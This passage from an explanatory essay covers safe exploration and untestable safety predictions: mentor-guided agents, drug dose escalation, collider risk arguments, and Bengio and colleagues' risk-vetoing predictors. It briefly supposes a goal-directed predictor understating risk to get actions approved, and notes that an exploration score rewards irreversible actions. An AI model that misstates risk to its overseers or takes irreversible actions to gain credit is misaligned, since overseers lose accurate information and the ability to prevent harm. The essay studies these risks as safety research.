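Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than the other agents, which fell into the traps. It asked for help on 6.7% of its steps (with a reported spread of ±2.5 percentage points). Mentee did better than the mentor because it could stay near a dispenser once the mentor had led it to one. It might have done better still, but the mentor sometimes led it away, and Mentee's approximate planning made it slow to return.

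The comparison favours Mentee, since only Mentee had help from a mentor who knew where the traps were. Its starting beliefs probably protected it as well. It gave each unseen square a one in four chance of holding a trap, so it had little reason to step onto an unseen square without the mentor. With more optimistic beliefs, it might have walked into a trap by itself.

### Learning from what an advisor avoids

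Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning closes the second gap by treating an advisor's choices as evidence about danger. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take the best long-term action with a probability greater than some small number ε.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and how the advisor behaves in it. From time to time, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its credences, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it still takes seriously. If even one of them implies that the advisor would never take this action, the agent delegates to the advisor instead.

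In Kosoy's example of a trap, the agent doesn't know which of two actions, a and b, would ruin it. If it has an advisor, it delegates the first step to the advisor, because either action could be the one the advisor would avoid. If the advisor takes a, the agent knows that b is the trap, and it never has to delegate again.

In longer problems the agent loses some reward while it learns. Kosoy proves upper limits on this loss and on how often the agent delegates. If the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the limit on its total loss becomes only 8 times as high, so the limit on its average loss per step is halved. The limit on the number of delegations only doubles. The limits also grow with the number of hypotheses, and doubling that number makes the limit on total loss almost three times as high. The agent's designers must also fix in advance how far ahead it plans.

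Kosoy's agent would leave the villager's mushroom alone as long as it took seriously at least one hypothesis on which the villager would never eat it. The pessimist with a β of 0.95 would too, because "deadly", at 10%, is too probable to ignore. Of these three agents, only Mentee would eat it. But Kosoy's proof covers only worlds with a finite number of states, where an agent can learn what the advisor does in each. Cohen and colleagues wanted an agent for worlds in which the same situation may never occur twice.

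### Can the learner go beyond its mentor?

A learner can overcome its mentor's limits to some extent. In the grid, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor, which wandered at random. In a bandit problem, where no arm is a trap, an advisor who pulls arms at random meets both of Kosoy's conditions, and the agent learns which arm is best. In both cases the learner finds out from the mentor what is possible and then chooses better than the mentor did.

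However, an agent that relies on a mentor can't count on discovering actions the mentor never takes. Kosoy's agent is guaranteed to approach the best possible performance only if its advisor sometimes takes the best action. If the advisor takes it one time in a hundred, an agent that delegates a hundred times in the same situation has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. If the best food in the wood is one that no villager has ever eaten, this condition fails and the agent may never discover that food. Mentee doesn't need this condition, but it is guaranteed only to match the mentor.

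Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They know of no stronger guarantee for worlds in general that doesn't also lead to the agent being destroyed or incapacitated, though they don't claim that none exists.

Designers could let the learner act for itself and have the mentor step in when an action looks dangerous. This would give the learner more freedom, and Cohen and colleagues think it is the better arrangement if the mentor can recognize every danger. Often a mentor can't, however. A villager may never have boiled two particular plants together because it never occurred to him, and if the forager suggested it, he might see no reason to object. The villager's habits keep him away from dangers he couldn't name, but they protect the learner only while the villager chooses the actions.

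### Layers of knowledge

The villager probably knows which mushrooms are safe because some of his ancestors ate the wrong ones and the survivors remembered. So relying on a mentor moves the problem back to earlier generations without explaining how anyone first learned safely.

Kosoy has suggested that some worlds are arranged in layers, so that exploring each layer teaches an agent enough to explore the next one safely. A simple learner explores first. It has only a small chance of falling into a trap each day, and it explores for a limited time, so its total risk stays low. For example, if the daily risk is 1 in 100,000 and it explores for 1,000 days, the total risk is about 1%. A more powerful learner, which could do more damage, then starts with everything the first one learned, which keeps its risk low too. Evolution, human societies and individual people might be three such learners,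 each building on the one before.

There are reasons to think the real world is partly like this. The effects of most actions stay local and fade with time. Small things often behave like large ones, so a nation can learn from a city's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues remark that parents also try to make the world a place where a child may break an arm but not her neck, until she can judge for herself which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

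But most species that ever lived have died out, so the early layers were hardly safe for those who explored them. People also can't learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error. Kosoy answers that they already know enough from earlier layers not to start one. That may be true, but it isn't clear how anyone could establish, before exploring a new technology, that they know enough to avoid its dangers. The idea describes the kind of world in which safe learning is possible, but gives an agent no way to check whether it lives in one.

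### Raising the dose

Doctors who give a new drug to people for the first time have no mentor, since nobody has taken it before. They have long explored doses step by step, and cancer trials commonly use the 3+3 rule. Three patients receive a low dose. If none of them has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one of them does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if none of those three is affected. If two or more patients at the same dose are affected, the doctors stop raising it and usually settle on the next lower dose.

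| Chance of a severe side effect for each patient | Chance that the doctors raise the dose further |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule is crude because it uses so few patients. At a dose that severely affects three patients in ten, doctors raise the dose about half the time. The rule still limits harm because only a few people are exposed at each step. Like SafeOpt, it assumes that a slightly higher dose is only slightly more dangerous. It also assumes that side effects appear before the next patients are treated.

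That second assumption failed in March 2006, in a London hospital trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant to stimulate immune cells. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. The first step looked small because the dose was a five-hundredth of one that monkeys had tolerated. But staff started the infusions only about ten minutes apart, and severe symptoms took about an hour to appear, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the other five. All six suffered a violent immune reaction and organ failure. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

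The trial had two separate faults. The starting dose was far too high for people, and the researchers gave the drug to six men without waiting to see how the first reacted. Later research suggested the dose was too high because some immune cells that carry the drug's target in humans lack it in those monkeys. Even without knowing this, the researchers could have given the drug to one man and watched him for a day, and one person would have fallen ill instead of six.

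The European Medicines Agency's 2007 guideline for first trials in humans dealt with both faults. It advised giving the first dose to one person and observing the result before treating the next. It also told researchers choosing a starting dose to consider the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect, as well as the largest dose that seemed harmless in animals.

A delay helps only if someone uses the information that arrives in the meantime. In January 2016, a volunteer in a trial of an experimental drug in Rennes, France, went to hospital one evening after several daily doses. The next morning, staff gave another dose to the five others in his group. He later died, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms. In 2017, the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline on early trials, adding detail on when to stop a trial and on reviewing results before continuing.

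### AI agents that explore before a task

AI agents built on language models now explore computer environments before starting work. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how well they do this. They put agents into three text-based worlds for household chores, science experiments and crafting objects from raw materials. The agents had up to 100 steps to look around, with no task to complete. The researchers scored each agent on the share of a world's places, objects and possible actions it discovered. They then gave the agent's written summary to a small model, Qwen3-4B, and checked whether the summary helped it do tasks in that world.

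| Exploring agent | Average share discovered | Change in the small model's success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained only on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Poor exploration was worse than none, because it filled the summary with guesses and gaps. Training on tasks alone made Qwen3-4B explore less. In one bedroom, an agent trained this way stopped after one step and had discovered nothing. Another agent, which Ye and colleagues had also rewarded for exploring, took 49 steps and discovered 87% of what there was to find.

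That mixed training also improved task performance. Trained on five parts task practice to one part exploration, Qwen3-4B succeeded at 77.2% of tasks without exploring first and 79.5% after exploring. Trained on tasks alone, it succeeded at 73.9% and 73.5%, respectively. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may explore better.

The agents had instructions to track which actions were reversible. The results don't show whether they did, because the score doesn't measure it. An agent got credit for a possible action only by carrying it out successfully. An agent that recognized an action as irreversible and didn't take it would therefore have scored lower than one that did, and training on this score would reward taking such actions.

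In a simulated kitchen this does no harm, because researchers can restart the program. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that agents that explore better could affect their surroundings in unexpected ways, and recommend limiting agents' permissions, monitoring them, and having humans oversee high-stakes actions. To find out whether an agent explores safely, researchers would also have to record what it could no longer do after exploring, and which of its changes it could not reverse.

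## How far can a prediction of safety be trusted when it cannot be tested?

Doctors can raise a dose in steps and stop if a patient falls ill, but some acts can't be tried on a small scale first. If the first run of an experiment might destroy a town, or the planet, the people in charge have to rely on a calculation, and they may get no chance to correct it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

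Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the chance of disaster if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. The overall chance of disaster is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the forager has a guidebook that gives a 5% risk of death from her mushroom. She thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the book describes another region, in which case she would put the risk in her own wood at 60%. Her overall risk is

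(0.05 × 0.75) + (0.60 × 0.25) = 0.1875,

or about 19%. If she were sure of the book, she should taste the mushroom. But tasting stops paying at a risk of about 17%, so once she allows for the chance that she has the wrong book, she should leave the mushroom alone.

When the calculated risk is tiny, the risk from a flawed calculation can make up almost the whole total. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report's calculated chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The same doubts would barely change a reported risk of 10%.

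A one in a thousand chance that a paper is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all scrutinized papers as closely as the top journals do, and many flawed papers don't call for retraction.

An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

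### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues illustrate a failed model with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. They give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, while Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, gives 6 to 7 in *66 years ago*. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

According to Sonicbomb, a website about nuclear tests, the fuel was 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. The designers expected the lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the lithium-7 to be inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also broke up the lithium-7, which made more tritium. Ord and colleagues say that the designers understood the relevant physics but left this reaction out of their model, and that it supplied most of the energy.

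*Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, reports that fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. The authorities evacuated three atolls, and about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

Sonicbomb reports that J. Carson Mark, who led theoretical design at Los Alamos, thought the yield might be up to 20% higher than calculated. Adding 20% to the highest prediction, 8 megatons, gives only 9.6 megatons. A margin of that size can cover small errors in the numbers, but not a reaction that nobody included in the calculation.

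### Two colliders

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together, some people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he seems to have started a second scare by discussing strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press picked up the idea. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that later work in string theory undermined the assumptions behind his reassurance about black holes.

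Wilczek and three other physicists then reviewed the dangers. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000), concluded that established physics "firmly excluded" the disasters and that there was no reason to delay.

Part of the case for safety was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many at far higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would usually be moving fast, which would make it less likely to react with other matter than a slow one made in a collider. Another group of physicists allowed for this by estimating how many strangelets would form in space, slow down and end up in stars. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

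Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times the risk it was meant to establish.

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. The few foragers who survive thirty new foods likewise have only weak evidence that new foods are safe. After correcting for this effect, Tegmark and Bostrom still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

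Critics also objected to how the physicists had reasoned. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* explains that researchers normally ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, because science would otherwise slow down. But when an error could destroy the planet, even a one in a million chance of being wrong is too high to ignore. Kent (2004) argues in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that it is hard to make this kind of argument reassuring enough. The laboratory running RHIC also had an interest in the answer, because a delay could have benefited CERN, the European laboratory that was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*.

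Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's 2008 safety analysis of the LHC was better protected against error because it used three arguments. Several theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or similar black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

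The analysis gave no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Suppose the analysis had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it was flawed, the chance of disaster was only one in a billion. The overall risk would be about 10⁻¹³, which is tiny but 10²⁷ times his upper limit.

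Ord and colleagues asked how small the LHC's risk would have to be to be acceptable. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, in a world of 6.5 billion, the chance of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety report's argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low, and concluded that the report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

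That figure is the weakest part of their case, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Correcting the RHIC argument, for example, lowered the estimated risk. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea how likely disaster would be if the safety arguments failed. They have shown that the physicists were too confident in their numbers, but not that the colliders were dangerous. Both machines later ran without disaster, but that doesn't settle the question, since we would expect the same result whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

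### Testing the argument instead of the act

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid every action, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that if there is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to cause a disaster, holding it is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out.

Another objection is that their own argument may be flawed. They accept this, but even if there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the weighted average is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's estimate.

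Someone who can't test an act can often test the argument for its safety. Suppose the guidebook describes five common trees, and the forager finds all five in her wood. She thinks this was certain if she has the right book and had a 0.1 chance if she has the wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she has the wrong book falls from 0.25 to

(0.25 × 0.1) / [(0.25 × 0.1) + (0.75 × 1)] = 0.03.

She has learned something about the danger by looking at trees. Her overall risk falls to about 7%, so she can taste the mushroom after all.

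Ord and colleagues recommend several ways to check a prediction of safety that cannot be tested directly. If a method predicts both small and large accidents, people can compare its predictions of small ones with the record. Other researchers can repeat the calculation or use a different theory. One team can argue that the act is safe while another tries to show that it isn't.

### How sure is sure enough?

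People have to stop checking at some point and decide. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they can't do this on the evidence alone. Since evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

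This is the threshold for outright belief, W/(R + W), applied to science. If wrongly calling a drug safe is 999 times as bad as rightly calling it safe is good, a scientist needs to be at least 99.9% sure the drug is safe before calling it safe.

An obvious reply is that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) defends this view with the example of a polio vaccine. The evidence that a batch contains no live virus might be strong enough to justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so a scientist can't choose one standard of proof that suits every use. If she reports a probability, each user can apply the standard that fits their use.

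Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% must accept the hypothesis that it is 5%, and so must make the same judgement about that hypothesis. A defender of Jeffrey could answer that having a credence of 5% doesn't require accepting a further claim about that credence. But someone has to work out a published risk estimate and decide when to stop looking for mistakes, and the RHIC reviewers had more reason to keep looking than someone inspecting belt buckles. They could also have reported the chance that they were wrong, but then they would have had to decide when that second estimate was good enough.

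Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the format in which they must report their results. For example, if an official form allows only "low", "medium" or "high" risk, an adviser whose credence is near a boundary has to choose which error to risk.

Jeffrey is right that scientists needn't decide whether a collider should run. Rudner's point still applies to how carefully they check the risk estimate they report, and whoever receives the estimate needs to know how likely it is to be wrong.

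### Using the most worrying plausible theory

The forager reached her figure of 19% by averaging over two theories. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a more cautious calculation, which a computer could use to veto an AI system's actions. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the true theory of the world. The committee can't underestimate the true risk if it uses the highest risk that any member predicts, whereas in a vote the other members may outvote the one with the true theory.

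The method leaves out the least plausible theories. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible by the agent's present credence, and keeps a theory if its credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest risk predicted by any theory it has kept.

| Theory | Her credence | Share of the total so far | Risk of death |
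|---|---|---|---|
| The book describes this wood | 0.75 | 1 | 5% |
| The book describes another region | 0.24 | 0.24 | 60% |
| The book confuses two species | 0.01 | 0.01 | 95% |

Her average risk is still about 19%. With α at 0.05, the method keeps the first two theories and gives a risk of 60%. With α at 0.005, it keeps all three and gives 95%. The pessimistic agent that relied on a mentor used a similar list to choose its actions, but this method only rejects actions that are too dangerous.

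The guarantee depends on how far an agent's credence in the true theory can fall. Because the true theory describes the process that produces the data, evidence rarely counts heavily against it. The chance that this credence ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues use this to prove that if α is less than δ times the starting credence, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method never underestimates the risk. If the forager's starting credence in the true theory was 0.1 and she wants to be 95% sure, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. She would then have to treat the mushroom as 95% likely to kill her.

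One test of the method used a bandit with ten arms that exploded if it ever gave too large a reward. There were 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, the method rejected few actions and the bandit often exploded. Values in between did about as well as averaging over the theories.

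Limiting the risk of each action doesn't stop the risks from adding up as an agent keeps exploring. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one, even if the agent knows every risk exactly.

### A predictor without goals

Real problems involve too many theories for a computer to check all of them, so a trained program would have to estimate the risks. If that program had goals, it might understate a risk to get an action approved. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and other researchers therefore proposed "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals. They argue that an AI agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and few means to act. They acknowledge that goal-directed behaviour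 might still arise in subtle ways.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal in two main ways. The first is to separate facts from claims in the training data. A company's statement that its product is safe would count as evidence that the company made the statement, not that the product is safe. The program would then have to explain what people say instead of learning to imitate it.

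Second, training would never reward a prediction for its effects. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so it couldn't improve its training score by changing the world, as the forecaster could by starting a bank run. Separate code, which people could inspect, would withhold any prediction if the predicted harm was too high.

They prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

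Possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the most that training could multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

These two numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a predictor could cause a major disaster only by hiding the danger consistently across many questions, and few predictors would do that by accident. They argue that C is small because training does not reward causing harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the bound, like the conclusion of a collider report, holds only if its assumptions do. The paper also sets requirements for separating facts from claims but does not give a finished algorithm.

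*AI Safety* (September 2026) makes the predictor one part of a larger system. If an AI agent proposed installing a software update, for example, the predictor would estimate the consequences, but people would also rely on independent verification and limits on what the agent could do. This follows Ord and colleagues' advice not to rely on one argument, provided that the checks don't all share the same mistake.

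### The theory on nobody's list

All of these methods can fail if nobody has thought of the true theory. The 2024 guarantee requires the agent to give that theory a starting credence above zero. The bandit experiment met this condition automatically, because the true setting was always one of the 1,024. But the designers of Castle Bravo treated lithium-7 as inert. Comparing many models and using the one that predicted the largest explosion wouldn't have helped them if every model had made the same mistake.

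If an agent that follows Bayes' rule doesn't have the true theory on its list, it tends to settle on whichever listed theory best predicts the data. That theory can predict ordinary events very well and still be wrong about a disaster that has never happened, so more data may not reveal that the true theory is missing.

The 2026 paper assumes that at least one correct model is on the list. It defends this by allowing models of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, which should be enough to express any known scientific theory. But longer models get less credence. If the true model took 100 bits to write down, its starting credence might be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²⁹. To get the 2024 guarantee, an agent would have to set α below that and take seriously a vast number of far-fetched theories, some of which would probably predict disaster whatever it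 did. The agent may then never act, though a shorter list may leave out the true model. The 2024 paper leaves this overcaution as an open problem, and suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

The 2026 theorem by Bengio and colleagues concerns harm that someone could foresee from the available data. They say it doesn't settle whether those data are enough to recognize the relevant dangers. The theorem would not cover a harmful mistake that the predictor made only because it lacked evidence.

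The forager could add "something I haven't thought of" to her list and give it a credence of 0.01. But she can't work out the risk of death under a theory she doesn't have, so she would have to guess it. Ord and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they asked how likely a collider disaster would be if the safety arguments were wrong.
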